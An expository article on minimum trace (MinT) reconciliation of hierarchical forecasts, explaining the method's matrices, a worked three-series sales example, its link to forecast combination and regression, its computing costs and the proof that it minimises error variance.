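# MinT reconciliation of hierarchical forecasts: the minimum-variance mapping and its unbiasedness assumption

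## Why separately made forecasts do not add up

Minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, adjusts the forecasts of a total and its parts so that they add up. It starts with forecasts that people or models produced separately for each series. MinT replaces each forecast with a weighted combination of all of them, using weights that minimise the total variance of the forecast errors on the assumption that the original forecasts are unbiased. *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* (Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2019) gave the method its present form.

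Organisations need reconciliation wherever they plan at several levels of detail. One of the researchers behind *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) had worked for a maker of disposable tableware that wanted forecasts for all its paper plates together, for each type of plate, and for each type at each distribution outlet. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) reviews applications in economics, energy, tourism, retail demand and demography. A hierarchical time series is a set of series, each a run of measurements over time, in which some are always exact sums of others. The most detailed ones are the bottom series, from which all the others can be computed.

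### A total and two parts

A firm sells in two regions, A and B, and T is its total sales. Three people separately forecast next month's sales, giving base forecasts of 105 units for T, 60 for A and 40 for B. The regional forecasts sum to 100, so head office will plan for 5 more units than the regional forecasts support. Forecasts are coherent when they satisfy the same sums as the data. The base forecasts here are incoherent because the forecast for T exceeds the sum of the other two by 5.

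Actual sales will add up and these three forecasts do not, so at least one forecast must be wrong, but the incoherence alone is not enough to tell which.

Matrices make the bookkeeping general. Put all m series in a column y, here (T, A, B), and the n bottom series in a column b, here (A, B). The summing matrix S turns the bottom series into all the series, y = Sb:

```
           A   B
      T  [ 1   1 ]
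S  =  A  [ 1   0 ]        C = [ 1  1 ]
      B  [ 0   1 ]
```

The top block of S is the aggregation block C, which has one row for each aggregate. Below it is an identity matrix, which copies each bottom series unchanged. A second matrix, U, has one column for each constraint. Here its only column is (1, −1, −1), and multiplying its transpose by the base forecasts gives the incoherence, Uᵀŷ = 105 − 60 − 40 = 5. The product is always zero for coherent numbers, so UᵀS = 0. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) uses the same construction but writes U as S⊥.

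A tree with two levels of splitting works the same way. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2022), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, draw one with eight series, five of them at the bottom. In the notation of the sales example, region A now has two shops and region B has three:

```
        A1  A2  B1  B2  B3                 T   A   B
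  T   [  1   1   1   1   1 ]        T   [  1   0   0 ]
  A   [  1   1   0   0   0 ]        A   [  0   1   0 ]
  B   [  0   0   1   1   1 ]        B   [  0   0   1 ]
  A1  [  1   0   0   0   0 ]        A1  [ -1  -1   0 ]
  A2  [  0   1   0   0   0 ]        A2  [ -1  -1   0 ]
  B1  [  0   0   1   0   0 ]        B1  [ -1   0  -1 ]
  B2  [  0   0   0   1   0 ]        B2  [ -1   0  -1 ]
  B3  [  0   0   0   0   1 ]        B3  [ -1   0  -1 ]

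              S                                U
```

C is now the top three rows of S, and U is an identity matrix stacked on the negative of C's transpose. Each column of U compares one aggregate with the sum of the shops beneath it. U doesn't need a column for T = A + B because that rule follows from the other three.

In a grouped structure, the same bottom series sum in more than one way. If the firm sells two products in its two regions, sales of the first product in region A belong both to region A and to that product, and a single tree cannot represent both memberships. S can, because it has a row for each region and a row for each product. The number of series grows quickly. Athanasopoulos (2014), in *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*, counts 111 series when Australian domestic tourism is divided by geography alone, from the country through 7 states and 27 zones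 to 76 regions. Dividing each of these by four purposes of travel adds 444 more, for a total of 555, of which 304 are bottom series.

Some accounts do not fit even this form. Australian GDP is the sum of a list of incomes and also of a list of expenditures, and the two lists have no common bottom level. For such cases, the 2023 paper with the same title as Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's talk sorts the variables into free and constrained ones instead of bottom and upper series.

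### Error, bias, variance and trace

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose region A sells 57 and region B sells 45, for a total of 102. The errors are −3 for T, −3 for A and 5 for B. Subtracting the errors of A and B from that of T gives −5, which is the incoherence with its sign reversed. With the same forecasts, any other sales figures would also give −5, because actual total sales always equal the sum of regional sales, so the outcomes cancel.

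Bias is the average error over the long run. Variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average, and is the mean of their squared distances from it. A forecast that is always 4 too high has a bias but no variance, while one that is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half has a variance of 100 and no bias. The average squared error, which is what most users care about, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. MinT assumes unbiased forecasts because minimising variance amounts to minimising squared error only when bias is absent.

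Errors in different series also move together. If a wet month depresses sales everywhere, the forecasts for A and B will both be too high, and their errors have a positive covariance, meaning that the product of their deviations from their own averages is positive on average. The error covariance matrix W contains the variances and covariances of all the series. For the sales example, it is a 3 × 3 matrix with the three variances on the diagonal and each pair's covariance appearing twice off it, which makes six distinct numbers. The trace of W, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total error variance over all series. W depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecasts are made.

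### Why good forecasts disagree

Separately made forecasts can fail to add up even when no forecaster is careless. Whether three perfect forecasters would agree depends on what each of them knows.

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of all the values the series might still take, given the available information. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the conditional mean of T equals the conditional mean of A plus that of B. Nguyen and colleagues state this as a proposition for any hierarchical time series and any information set. The equality requires the same information set for every series, but in practice the model for T usually uses only the history of T, the model for A only the history of A, and so on.

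Nguyen and colleagues built an artificial example to isolate this effect. A hidden common factor carries over 60 per cent of its value from one period to the next, with fresh noise added each time. Each of two parts equals 1 plus 0.8 times the factor plus its own noise, and the total is their sum. Because they chose these rules, they could derive the ideal forecast of each series from its own past, free of parameter estimation error. Each forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of past values, with smaller weights on older values. The latest value gets a weight of 0.36 in the total's forecast and 0.27 in each part's.

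If one part comes in one unit above its usual level and the other part is unchanged, the forecast for the first part rises by 0.27. The total has also risen by one unit, but its forecast rises by 0.36, leaving a gap of 0.09 between the total's forecast and the sum of the parts' forecasts. This gap arises even when each forecast is made correctly, because the noise in the two parts partly averages out in their sum. A movement in the total is therefore a better clue to the hidden factor than the same movement in one part, so its ideal weight is larger.

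In practice, separately made forecasts also fail to add up for cruder reasons. Software often selects a different type of model for each series and estimates its parameters from a short record. People also adjust forecasts by judgement, and some forecasters know things that the data do not contain. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a finance ministry forecasting government spending may already have next year's schedule of government payments.

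As *10.3 Base and coherent forecasts* notes, separately made forecasts do add up when the forecaster applies a very simple method to all series, such as the naïve forecast, which repeats the last value. The same holds for any rule that gives the past values of every series the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues prove that least squares regression of every series on one common set of predictors also gives coherent results, though its coefficients become very imprecise when there are many predictors and the record is short. However, a rule that suits one level of the hierarchy may work poorly at another, because low-level series are detailed but noisy and high-level ones are smoother but can lack detail, as *13 Forecasting hierarchies* observes.

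### Bottom-up and top-down

For decades forecasters avoided the problem by forecasting only one level and deriving the others from it. *10.6 Mapping matrices*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, expresses all such methods in one form. A mapping matrix G, with n rows and m columns, turns the base forecasts ŷ into new bottom forecasts, which are then summed using S. The final forecasts, SGŷ, add up for any G because every level is calculated from the same bottom forecasts.

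Bottom-up forecasting keeps the forecasts of the parts and sums them. Top-down forecasting keeps the forecast of the total and divides it by fixed proportions, here 60 and 40 per cent:

```
                 T    A    B                         T    A    B
bottom-up:  A [  0    1    0 ]      top-down:  A [  0.6   0    0 ]
            B [  0    0    1 ]                 B [  0.4   0    0 ]
```

With base forecasts of (105, 60, 40), bottom-up gives (100, 60, 40) and top-down gives (105, 63, 42). Each method discards the forecasts multiplied by its columns of zeros. Bottom-up discards the forecast of 105, including any information the forecaster drew from the smoother total, and relies on bottom-level data that can be hard to model. Top-down discards the forecasts of 60 and 40. According to OTexts' *11.2 Single level approaches*, this loses features of the individual series, such as special events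 and seasonal patterns that differ between them.

To set the proportions, a forecaster may average a part's historical shares or divide its average level by the average total. These methods can give slightly different results. If A sold 50 out of 100 in one month and 90 out of 120 in the next, its average share is 62.5 per cent, while its average level is 63.6 per cent of the average total. Neither method accounts for changes in the shares over time. A later variant takes the proportions from the base forecasts of the parts, so forecasts of 60 for A and 40 for B give 60/100 and 40/100. These forecasts then affect how the total is divided but not its size. In trees with more levels, forecasters can also use a middle-out approach, which starts from an intermediate level, sums upwards and divides downwards.

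Researchers have disputed which loss is worse since at least 1960, when Grunfeld and Griliches argued that detailed data are error-prone, so top-down forecasts may be more accurate. Orcutt and co-authors replied in 1968 that aggregation destroys a great deal of information. Hyndman and colleagues, who recount the debate, found some support for both sides in Australian tourism data. Over horizons of one to eight quarters, the average error for the national total was 6.69 per cent for top-down forecasts and 6.88 per cent for bottom-up. At the most detailed level, bottom-up forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 41.68 per cent against 50.48 per cent for top-down. Hyndman and colleagues attributed the strong bottom-up results to clear trends and seasonality even in the detailed series, and expected the method to do less well on noisier data. They also argued that top-down forecasts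 can never be unbiased, which Nguyen and colleagues dispute.

However, a forecaster does not have to choose. G can have non-zero entries in every column, so that all three base forecasts contribute to all three final ones, but good entries are difficult to find.

### From national accounts to MinT

Economists met a version of this problem during the Second World War. National accounts have to balance, but the estimates that go into them do not, because they come from different sources. Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, worked on measuring the precision of each component so that the adjustment could take it into account. In 1978, Byron recast the procedure as a constrained optimisation that finds the figures closest to the original estimates while satisfying the accounting identities, where a change to a reliable figure counts for more than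 the same change to a doubtful one. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) applies this method to forecasts, with base forecasts in place of the preliminary estimates and a covariance matrix as the measure of their quality.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that forecasters have a great advantage over national accountants, who never learn the true value of a component of national income. Someone forecasting next month's sales learns the true value next month, usually without measurement error, and can then see how far off each forecast was.

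In a 2011 paper, Hyndman and colleagues treated the problem as a regression. They wrote the base forecasts as ŷ = Sβ + ε, where β is the unknown conditional mean of the bottom series and ε is the difference between the base forecasts and the coherent conditional means. In the sales example, the forecasts 105, 60 and 40 give three equations in two unknowns. Generalised least squares solves such a system by giving more weight to the more reliable equations, which requires Σ, the covariance matrix of ε.

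Hyndman and colleagues did not have Σ, and thought that it might be impossible to estimate well with thousands of series. They therefore assumed, as an approximation, that the errors in ε add up across the hierarchy in the same way as the data. Under that assumption, Σ drops out of the solution, and ordinary least squares (OLS), which treats all equations alike, gives the same answer. The weights then depend only on the structure of the hierarchy. However, if the errors added up exactly, so would the base forecasts, and there would be nothing to reconcile. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was inexact but considered it close enough for any reasonable set of forecasts.

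The size of Σ is not the only obstacle to estimating it. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2015) showed in *Forecasting hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* that Σ is not identifiable, meaning that the available data cannot determine it. In the three-series example, β is unobserved, so the only observable combination of the errors ε is the one in which β cancels, the incoherence Uᵀε = Uᵀŷ. A long record of incoherences yields the variance of that single quantity, which is not enough to determine the six distinct entries of Σ.

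They avoided this problem in the 2015 working paper and the 2019 article by using W, the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors y − ŷ. Each month provides another set of these errors, like the −3, −3 and 5 above, so a forecaster with enough history can estimate W. They then found the G that minimises the trace of the covariance matrix of the reconciled forecast errors while leaving already coherent forecasts unchanged. The solution, G = (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹, has the same form as the earlier regression, with W in place of Σ.

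## Calculating the reconciled forecasts

To use this formula, a forecaster needs the base forecasts ŷ, the summing matrix S and the error covariance matrix W. Suppose for now that W is already at hand. The calculation then has three steps:

```
mapping matrix:           G = (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹
new bottom forecasts:     Gŷ
reconciled forecasts:     ỹ = SGŷ
```

G depends on the structure and on W but not on the forecasts, so a forecaster can compute it once and reuse it every month until W changes.

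Wickramasuriya's *Trace minimization for hierarchical or grouped time series* documents a function in the R package hts that carries out these steps. The user supplies a table of forecasts with one column per series and one row per horizon, a table of past errors with columns in the same order, and a description of the tree or groups. The past errors are in-sample residuals, the errors the forecasting models made on the data used to fit them. The function estimates W from these residuals and returns either all the reconciled forecasts or only those for the bottom series.

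Wickramasuriya and colleagues also derived a second expression for the same G:

```
G = J − JWU(UᵀWU)⁻¹Uᵀ
```

J is an n × m matrix of zeros and ones that picks the bottom series out of the full list. Used alone as the mapping matrix, it gives bottom-up forecasting, so the rest of the expression is a correction to the bottom-up forecasts. Summing the corrected forecasts with S gives a formula for every series at once:

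```
ỹ = ŷ − WU(UᵀWU)⁻¹Uᵀŷ
```

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Uᵀŷ measures the incoherence as one gap for each aggregate. UᵀWU is the covariance matrix of those gaps, and WU contains the covariances between each series' error and the corresponding combinations of errors. Together, these two matrices determine how much each gap changes each series' forecast.

### The sales example by hand

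Suppose that the past errors of the three sales forecasters give this matrix:

```
           T    A    B
     T  [ 11    6    3 ]
W =  A  [  6   12    0 ]
     B  [  3    0    5 ]
```

Region A's forecast is the least reliable, with an error variance of 12, and region B's is the most reliable. The two regions' errors are unrelated, but the total's errors tend to have the same sign as each region's.

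Since U is (1, −1, −1), each entry of WU is the first number in a row of W minus the other two:

```
T:  11 −  6 − 3 =  2
A:   6 − 12 − 0 = −6
B:   3 −  0 − 5 = −2
```

Applying the same rule to these three results gives UᵀWU = 2 + 6 + 2 = 10. The base forecasts were 105 for the total and 60 and 40 for its two components, so the gap is 105 − (60 + 40) = 5. Dividing the gap by 10 gives 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 times (2, −6, −2) from the base forecasts changes them by −1, +3 and +1. The reconciled forecasts are therefore 104, 63 and 41, and 63 + 41 = 104.

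| | T | A | B | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 105 | 60 | 40 | |
| Adjustment | −1 | +3 | +1 | |
| Reconciled forecast | 104 | 63 | 41 | |
| Error variance before | 11 | 12 | 5 | 28 |
| Error variance after | 10.6 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 23.6 |

Reconciliation reduces each series' error variance by the square of its entry in WU, divided by 10. For A, the reduction is 36/10 = 3.6. The trace falls by 4.4, or about 16 per cent, mostly because of A.

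The forecast for T has almost as large an error variance as the forecast for A, but moves only a third as far because its errors largely coincide with errors in the regional forecasts. Forecasts that are all wrong in the same direction can still add up, so a gap between the forecast for T and the sum of the regional forecasts is little evidence of that kind of error. Subtracting T's covariances with the regions, 6 and 3, from its variance of 11 leaves 2.

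MinT lowers the error variance on average over many months, but it can make the forecasts for a single month less accurate. With the sales from the previous section (57 in A, 45 in B and 102 in total), the base errors were −3 for A, 5 for B and −3 for the total. The reconciled errors are −6, 4 and −2, in the same order. The sum of squared errors rises from 43 to 56 because MinT raised the forecast for A, which was already too high.

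The mapping matrix itself is:

```
         T     A     B
A  [   0.6   0.4  −0.6 ]
B  [   0.2  −0.2   0.8 ]
```

Unlike the bottom-up and top-down matrices, this matrix has no zeros. Its negative entries mean that a higher forecast for B lowers the reconciled forecast for A, because for a given total, more sales in B leave fewer for A.

The first form of the formula gives the same matrix with more work. It requires the inverse of W, whose entries are fractions with a denominator of 372, and then a second inverse:

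```
                   A      B
(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ =  A [  8.4  −1.2 ]
              B [ −1.2   4.6 ]
```

This intermediate result is the error covariance matrix of the reconciled regional forecasts. Its diagonal contains the 8.4 and 4.6 from the table, and its four entries sum to the 10.6 for the total. The two regions' errors were uncorrelated before reconciliation and now have a covariance of −1.2. If MinT assigns too much of the gap to one region, it tends to assign too little to the other.

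### What each form has to invert

The first form inverts W, which has m rows, and then SᵀW⁻¹S, which has n. The second inverts only UᵀWU, which has m − n rows, one for each aggregate. In the sales example, the first form inverts a 3 × 3 matrix and a 2 × 2 matrix, while the second only divides by 10. For the 555 Australian tourism series, the first form inverts matrices with 555 and 304 rows, and the second inverts one with 251. Most hierarchies have far fewer aggregates than bottom series, so the saving is often larger.

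However, the first form leaves the smaller matrix to invert when there are more aggregates than bottom series and W is diagonal. For example, a firm that sells two products in two regions has four bottom series and five aggregates: the total, two regions and two products. Inverting a diagonal W only means taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry.

The second form can also work when W is singular (has no inverse). Suppose a contract fixes sales in region B, so that its forecast of 40 is always exact. Its row and column in W are then all zeros, and the first form fails because it needs the inverse of W. If the other entries stay the same, WU becomes (5, −6, 0) and UᵀWU becomes 11. The second form lowers T by 2.3 to about 102.7, raises A by 2.7 to about 62.7, and leaves B at its exact value of 40.

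A short record is a more common cause of the same problem. A sample covariance matrix is singular whenever there are fewer months of errors than series. The second form can work with fewer months, but it still needs at least as many months as there are aggregates. A matrix that a computer can barely invert may still give poor weights.

Both forms can fail when the hierarchy contains duplicate series. When a tourism zone contains only one region, for example, the zone and the region are the same series. If both have the same base forecast, the difference between them is zero every month, so UᵀWU contains a row of zeros and has no inverse. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* counts 30 duplicates among the 555 tourism series, which leaves 525 distinct series, 221 of them aggregates. It warns that the hts package keeps duplicates, which wastes memory and time and can cause numerical problems.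 Removing the duplicates before reconciling avoids these problems.

A result from Wickramasuriya (2021), *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, helps explain why the second form uses so little of the information in W. Part of every forecast error comes from the unpredictability of the series itself and would remain even with a perfect forecasting model. That part adds up across the hierarchy in the same way as the data, so multiplying by U removes it. Suppose that sales in A become more erratic, adding 4 to the error variances of A and T and to the covariance between them. Four entries of W change, but WU is still (2, −6, −2) and UᵀWU is still 10, so the adjustments do not change.

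Removing this part from W leaves Σ, the covariance matrix in the 2011 regression approach, which forecasters could not estimate. Wickramasuriya's proof therefore shows that the 2011 and 2019 methods lead to the same G, although they start from different covariance matrices. It also gives a new reason to consider OLS, since it is enough to assume that the base forecasts' deviations from the ideal forecasts are equal and unrelated. This is a weaker assumption than equal and unrelated base forecast errors.

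### An average of direct and indirect forecasts

The three base forecasts contain two forecasts for every series. Region A has its own forecast of 60, and the other two imply a second one, because a total of 105 with 40 in region B leaves 65 for A. In 1969 Bates and Granger studied how to average several forecasts of the same quantity, and derived the weights that minimise the error variance of the average. With two unbiased forecasts, the weight on the direct one is

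```
(variance of indirect − covariance) / (variance of direct + variance of indirect − 2 × covariance)
```

where the variances and the covariance are those of the two forecasts' errors. For region A, the error variance of the direct forecast is 12. The error of the indirect forecast is T's error minus B's, so its variance is 11 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 10. The covariance between the two errors is 6 − 0 = 6. The weight on the direct forecast is therefore (10 − 6)/(12 + 10 − 12) = 0.4, and the average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 65 = 63, exactly the MinT forecast. The same calculation works for the other two series:

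| Series | Direct forecast (error variance) | Indirect forecast (error variance) | Covariance | Weights | Average (error variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 105 (11) | 60 + 40 = 100 (17) | 9 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 104 (10.6) |
| A | 60 (12) | 105 − 40 = 65 (10) | 6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 63 (8.4) |
| B | 40 (5) | 105 − 60 = 45 (11) | 3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 41 (4.6) |

Region A gains most because its indirect forecast is better than its direct one. OLS ignores such differences. Nguyen and colleagues show that in a hierarchy of this shape, OLS always gives two thirds of the weight to the direct forecast and one third to the indirect one. In the sales example, OLS moves each forecast by a third of the gap, to about 103.3, 61.7 and 41.7.

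The weights always sum to 1, but individual weights can be negative or greater than 1. If the errors of the two forecasts for A had a covariance above 10, the direct forecast would receive a negative weight, and the reconciled forecast would lie outside the range between the two.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, prove that this reading holds for hierarchies and groups of any size. Take the tree from the previous section in which region A has two shops and region B has three. Their method produces four candidate forecasts for shop A1:

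- the direct forecast for A1
- A − A2
- T − A2 − B1 − B2 − B3
- T − A2 − B

The last candidate replaces the forecasts for the three shops in region B with the forecast for the whole region. In general, each bottom series has one direct candidate and one for each aggregate. Every other forecast for A1 that can be derived from the constraints is a weighted combination of these four, with weights that sum to 1. Li and colleagues show that any linear mapping that leaves coherent forecasts unchanged corresponds to a choice of such weights for each bottom series. MinT corresponds to the Bates–Granger weights.

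They also found that the best weights for one bottom series do not depend on how the errors of its candidates relate to those of another series' candidates. A forecaster can therefore solve a separate small problem for each bottom series, all in parallel. For plain MinT, this saves little arithmetic, since each problem involves a matrix with m − n + 1 rows, while the second form inverts one matrix with m − n rows for all the series. Solving them separately is more useful when a forecaster wants to restrict the weights directly, for example by pulling them towards a simple average.

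Earlier work had established only part of this connection. According to Li and colleagues, Hollyman and co-authors split a hierarchy into two-level pieces in 2021 and obtained averages of direct and indirect forecasts. Their method assumed that the bottom forecasts' errors were uncorrelated. It also used only the aggregates above each bottom series, so it would omit the fourth candidate for A1.

Li and colleagues wanted to make reconciliation easier to explain. A store manager may ask why forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions changed the forecast for bottled water. In a small hierarchy, a list of candidate forecasts and their weights is a clear answer. The list is less helpful for the tourism data, where every bottom series would have more than 200 candidates, many of them calculated by subtracting a long list of other forecasts from a total.

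### A regression on past incoherence

Nguyen and colleagues give a second interpretation, in which MinT is equivalent to a set of ordinary regressions when W is the sample covariance matrix (the average product of past errors). For each bottom series, the forecaster regresses the past errors of its base forecast on the past gaps between the aggregate forecasts and the sums of the bottom forecasts. The coefficients determine how much to change the new forecast in response to the new gaps.

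With a single gap, the coefficient is the average product of the error and the gap, divided by the average squared gap. For region A, this is 6/10 = 0.6. In past months when the forecast for T exceeded the sum of the regional forecasts by one unit, sales in A were 0.6 units above forecast on average. This month's gap is 5, so MinT raises the forecast for A by 3. The coefficient for B is 0.2, so MinT raises its forecast by 1.

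The same regression for T gives −0.2, so the forecast for the total falls by 1. The parts rise by 0.6 and 0.2 of the gap and the total falls by 0.2 of it, which closes the gap exactly.

MinT therefore changes forecasts only when they are incoherent. If the forecast for T had been 100 instead of 105, there would have been no gap, and MinT would have returned 100, 60 and 40 unchanged, even if the forecast for A had been 4 units too high every month for years. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this makes sense under MinT's assumption that the errors have mean zero given everything observed so far. Past data then contain nothing more that could improve the forecasts, and incoherence is the only remaining evidence of their errors.

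Some forecasters subtract each series' average error from its errors before computing W. The coefficients are then those of a regression with an intercept, but MinT uses only the slopes and omits the intercept, which would have corrected a constant bias.

Incoherence can still carry a lot of information. Nguyen and colleagues returned to their artificial example, in which a hidden factor drives two parts, and gave the forecaster of one part the next period's factor in advance. The other two forecasts still used only the past of their own series. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the mean squared errors of the three series summed to 7.78 for the base forecasts, 7.51 after OLS and 4.34 after MinT, while the lowest attainable value was 4. When the informed forecaster expects a change that the others have missed, a gap opens between the forecast of the total and the sum of the parts' forecasts,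 and MinT uses past gaps to determine which forecasts to adjust. It cannot quite reach 4 because its adjustments depend only on the size of the gap, not on the informed forecast itself.

### Computing time

For small hierarchies, the calculation is almost instantaneous. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* measured it in milliseconds.

A 2026 paper tests variants of MinT that are less sensitive to extreme values. With a simple choice of W, a variant based on Huber's loss, which penalises large deviations less than squared loss does, took about as long to compute as MinT. A variant based on absolute deviations took longer.

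The work needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows, so doubling the number of aggregates multiplies the work by about eight. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the M5 competition, a public contest in forecasting retail sales. Its data cover only 3,049 distinct products but have 12,350 aggregates, so even the second form requires inverting a matrix of about 150 million entries.

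Estimating W can also take a lot of computation. According to Sprangers and colleagues, the work for the shrunk covariance matrix that many forecasters use grows with the length of the record times the square of the number of series. The resulting matrix has few or no zeros, which rules out the faster methods for matrices that are mostly zeros. G usually has few or no zeros either. A forecaster computes G only once but has to apply it to every new set of forecasts. The online retailer bol, where Sprangers and colleagues tested their own method, needs new forecasts for millions of products every day.

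Much larger structures are feasible when W is diagonal. Wickramasuriya reports that simulations in 2017 reconciled nearly 5.5 million series in less than 10 minutes. That figure appears in a discussion of OLS and WLS, where W is the identity or another diagonal matrix, so it is not evidence about MinT with a full covariance matrix. A full W for 5.5 million series would have about 30 trillion entries. With a diagonal W, most entries of UᵀWU are often zero, and a program can solve the equations without computing an inverse. The hts function offers three solvers for these equations.

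*Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024) tries to avoid the large inversion by splitting a hierarchy into an upper part and several lower ones. It reconciles the upper part first, then passes the resulting forecasts and their covariance matrix down to the lower parts. The paper justifies this approach by stating that MinT has to invert a matrix with at least as many rows as there are bottom series. That is true of the first form, but the second inverts a matrix with only as many rows as there are aggregates, so the advantage over a well-programmed MinT is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

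*Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation on Networks* (2025) treats reconciliation as a network flow problem. For sparse networks with n series, it reports that the computation time of its method, FlowRec, grows as n² log n, compared with n³ for MinT. However, it describes FlowRec as the special case in which the weight matrix is the identity, so FlowRec does not use the differences in reliability that led MinT to move region A by 3 units and region B by only 1.

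Sprangers and colleagues drop the reconciliation step. They train a single model to forecast only the bottom series, with a training objective that also penalises errors in the aggregates, and then sum its forecasts. On the M5 data, this cut training and prediction times by up to a factor of ten compared with the best reconciliation methods. But the method cannot use separate forecasts of the aggregates, such as head office's forecast of 105.

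## Why the mapping minimises error variance, and what that guarantees

Among all mappings that leave coherent forecasts unchanged, MinT's G gives the reconciled errors the smallest total variance.

The projection constraint, SGS = S, requires coherent forecasts to stay unchanged. The bottom rows of SGS are GS and the bottom rows of S are an identity matrix, so the constraint is equivalent to GS = I. Bottom-up forecasting satisfies it, but top-down forecasting does not. If the three sales forecasters had submitted 100, 70 and 30, which add up, bottom-up would return the same numbers. Top-down with shares of 60 and 40 per cent would return 100, 60 and 40.

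### From base errors to reconciled errors

Actual sales are coherent, so a mapping that satisfies the constraint leaves them unchanged too: SGy = SGSb = Sb = y. Subtracting the reconciled forecasts SGŷ from both sides gives

```
y − SGŷ = SG(y − ŷ)
```

The reconciled errors are therefore the same weighted combinations of the base errors as the reconciled forecasts are of the base forecasts. Their average and covariance matrix follow directly:

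```
average reconciled error:                  SG × (average base error)
covariance matrix of reconciled errors:    SGWGᵀSᵀ
```

If the base forecasts are unbiased, their errors average zero, and so do the errors of MinT's reconciled forecasts. MinT minimises the trace of the reconciled errors' covariance matrix.

In the sales example, the constraint leaves only two numbers to choose. Let p be the share of the gap that the mapping adds to the forecast for region A, and q the share that it adds to B:

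```
          T       A       B
A  [      p     1 − p    −p   ]
B  [      q      −q     1 − q ]
```

With the W of the previous section, the error variances after reconciliation are

```
T:   10.6 + 10(p + q − 0.8)²
A:    8.4 + 10(p − 0.6)²
B:    4.6 + 10(q − 0.2)²
```

The squared terms cannot be negative, and all three are zero when p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, which are MinT's values. Other choices cost something:

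| Forecasts | p | q | T | A | B | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 11 | 12 | 5 | 28 |
| Bottom-up | 0 | 0 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 34 |
| Keep T and B, set A = T − B | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 26 |
| OLS | 1/3 | 1/3 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 24.7 |
| MinT | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 23.6 |

### The proof for any hierarchy

Call the MinT mapping G\* = (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹. Multiplying it by S gives G\*S = I, so it satisfies the constraint. Let G be any other mapping that does, and let D = G − G\* be the difference between them. Then DS = I − I = 0. Substituting G\* + D for G gives four terms:

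```
GWGᵀ = G*WG*ᵀ + G*WDᵀ + DWG*ᵀ + DWDᵀ
```

The second term is zero. W cancels against its inverse inside G\*, which leaves (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀDᵀ, and SᵀDᵀ is the transpose of DS. The third term is the transpose of the second, so it is zero as well. Multiplying what remains by S on the left and Sᵀ on the right gives

```
SGWGᵀSᵀ = SG*WG*ᵀSᵀ + SDWDᵀSᵀ
```

The last term is the covariance matrix of SD(y − ŷ), a set of weighted combinations of the base errors. Its diagonal entries are variances and cannot be negative, so no permitted mapping gives an error covariance matrix with a smaller trace than G\* does. When W is invertible, the last term has a trace of zero only if D is zero, so G\* is the only solution.

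For bottom-up forecasting in the sales example, DWDᵀ adds 3.6 to MinT's error variance for A, 0.4 to its error variance for B and 1.2 to the covariance between their errors. The variances rise from 8.4 to 12 for A and from 4.6 to 5 for B, and the covariance rises from −1.2 to 0.

*Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (Principato, Stoltz and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof, as a simplification of an earlier one. According to *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation* (Ando and Narita, 2022), the original 2019 argument by Wickramasuriya and colleagues minimised a lower bound on the trace, the total error variance of the bottom series alone. A mapping that minimises a lower bound does not always minimise the quantity above it, so a step was missing. Ando and Narita minimised the trace itself with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to handle constraints, and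 reached the same formula.

### Every series at once

Because every diagonal entry of the extra term in the proof is zero or positive, G\* minimises the error variance of each individual series as well as the trace. It also minimises any weighted sum of the variances with non-negative weights.

Ando and Narita illustrate this with a forecaster of national accounts, who cannot get a better forecast of GDP by accepting worse forecasts of consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. The forecaster might give GDP more weight because it usually attracts more attention than its components, but even multiplying its weight by 100 leads to the same mapping, because the best adjustments for the separate series already add up. In the sales example, the best choice for A is p = 0.6, the best for B is q = 0.2, and the best for T is p + q = 0.8. This also fills the gap in the 2019 proof,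 since minimising the total variance of the bottom series gives the same answer as minimising the total for all series.

Ando and Narita state their result for every symmetric, invertible weight matrix, which is too broad. With a large negative weight on a series, bigger errors in that series would lower the weighted total of squared errors, so the total would have no minimum. Principato and colleagues avoid this by allowing only weight matrices that can never make the total negative.

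The proof compares coherent forecasts with each other, so it does not cover the base forecasts. For those, the reduction in the covariance matrix is

```
W − SG*WG*ᵀSᵀ = WU(UᵀWU)⁻¹UᵀW
```

The right-hand side is the covariance matrix of MinT's adjustments, so its diagonal entries cannot be negative either. Wickramasuriya proves that MinT's mean squared error is no larger than that of OLS or the base forecasts, both in total and for each series.

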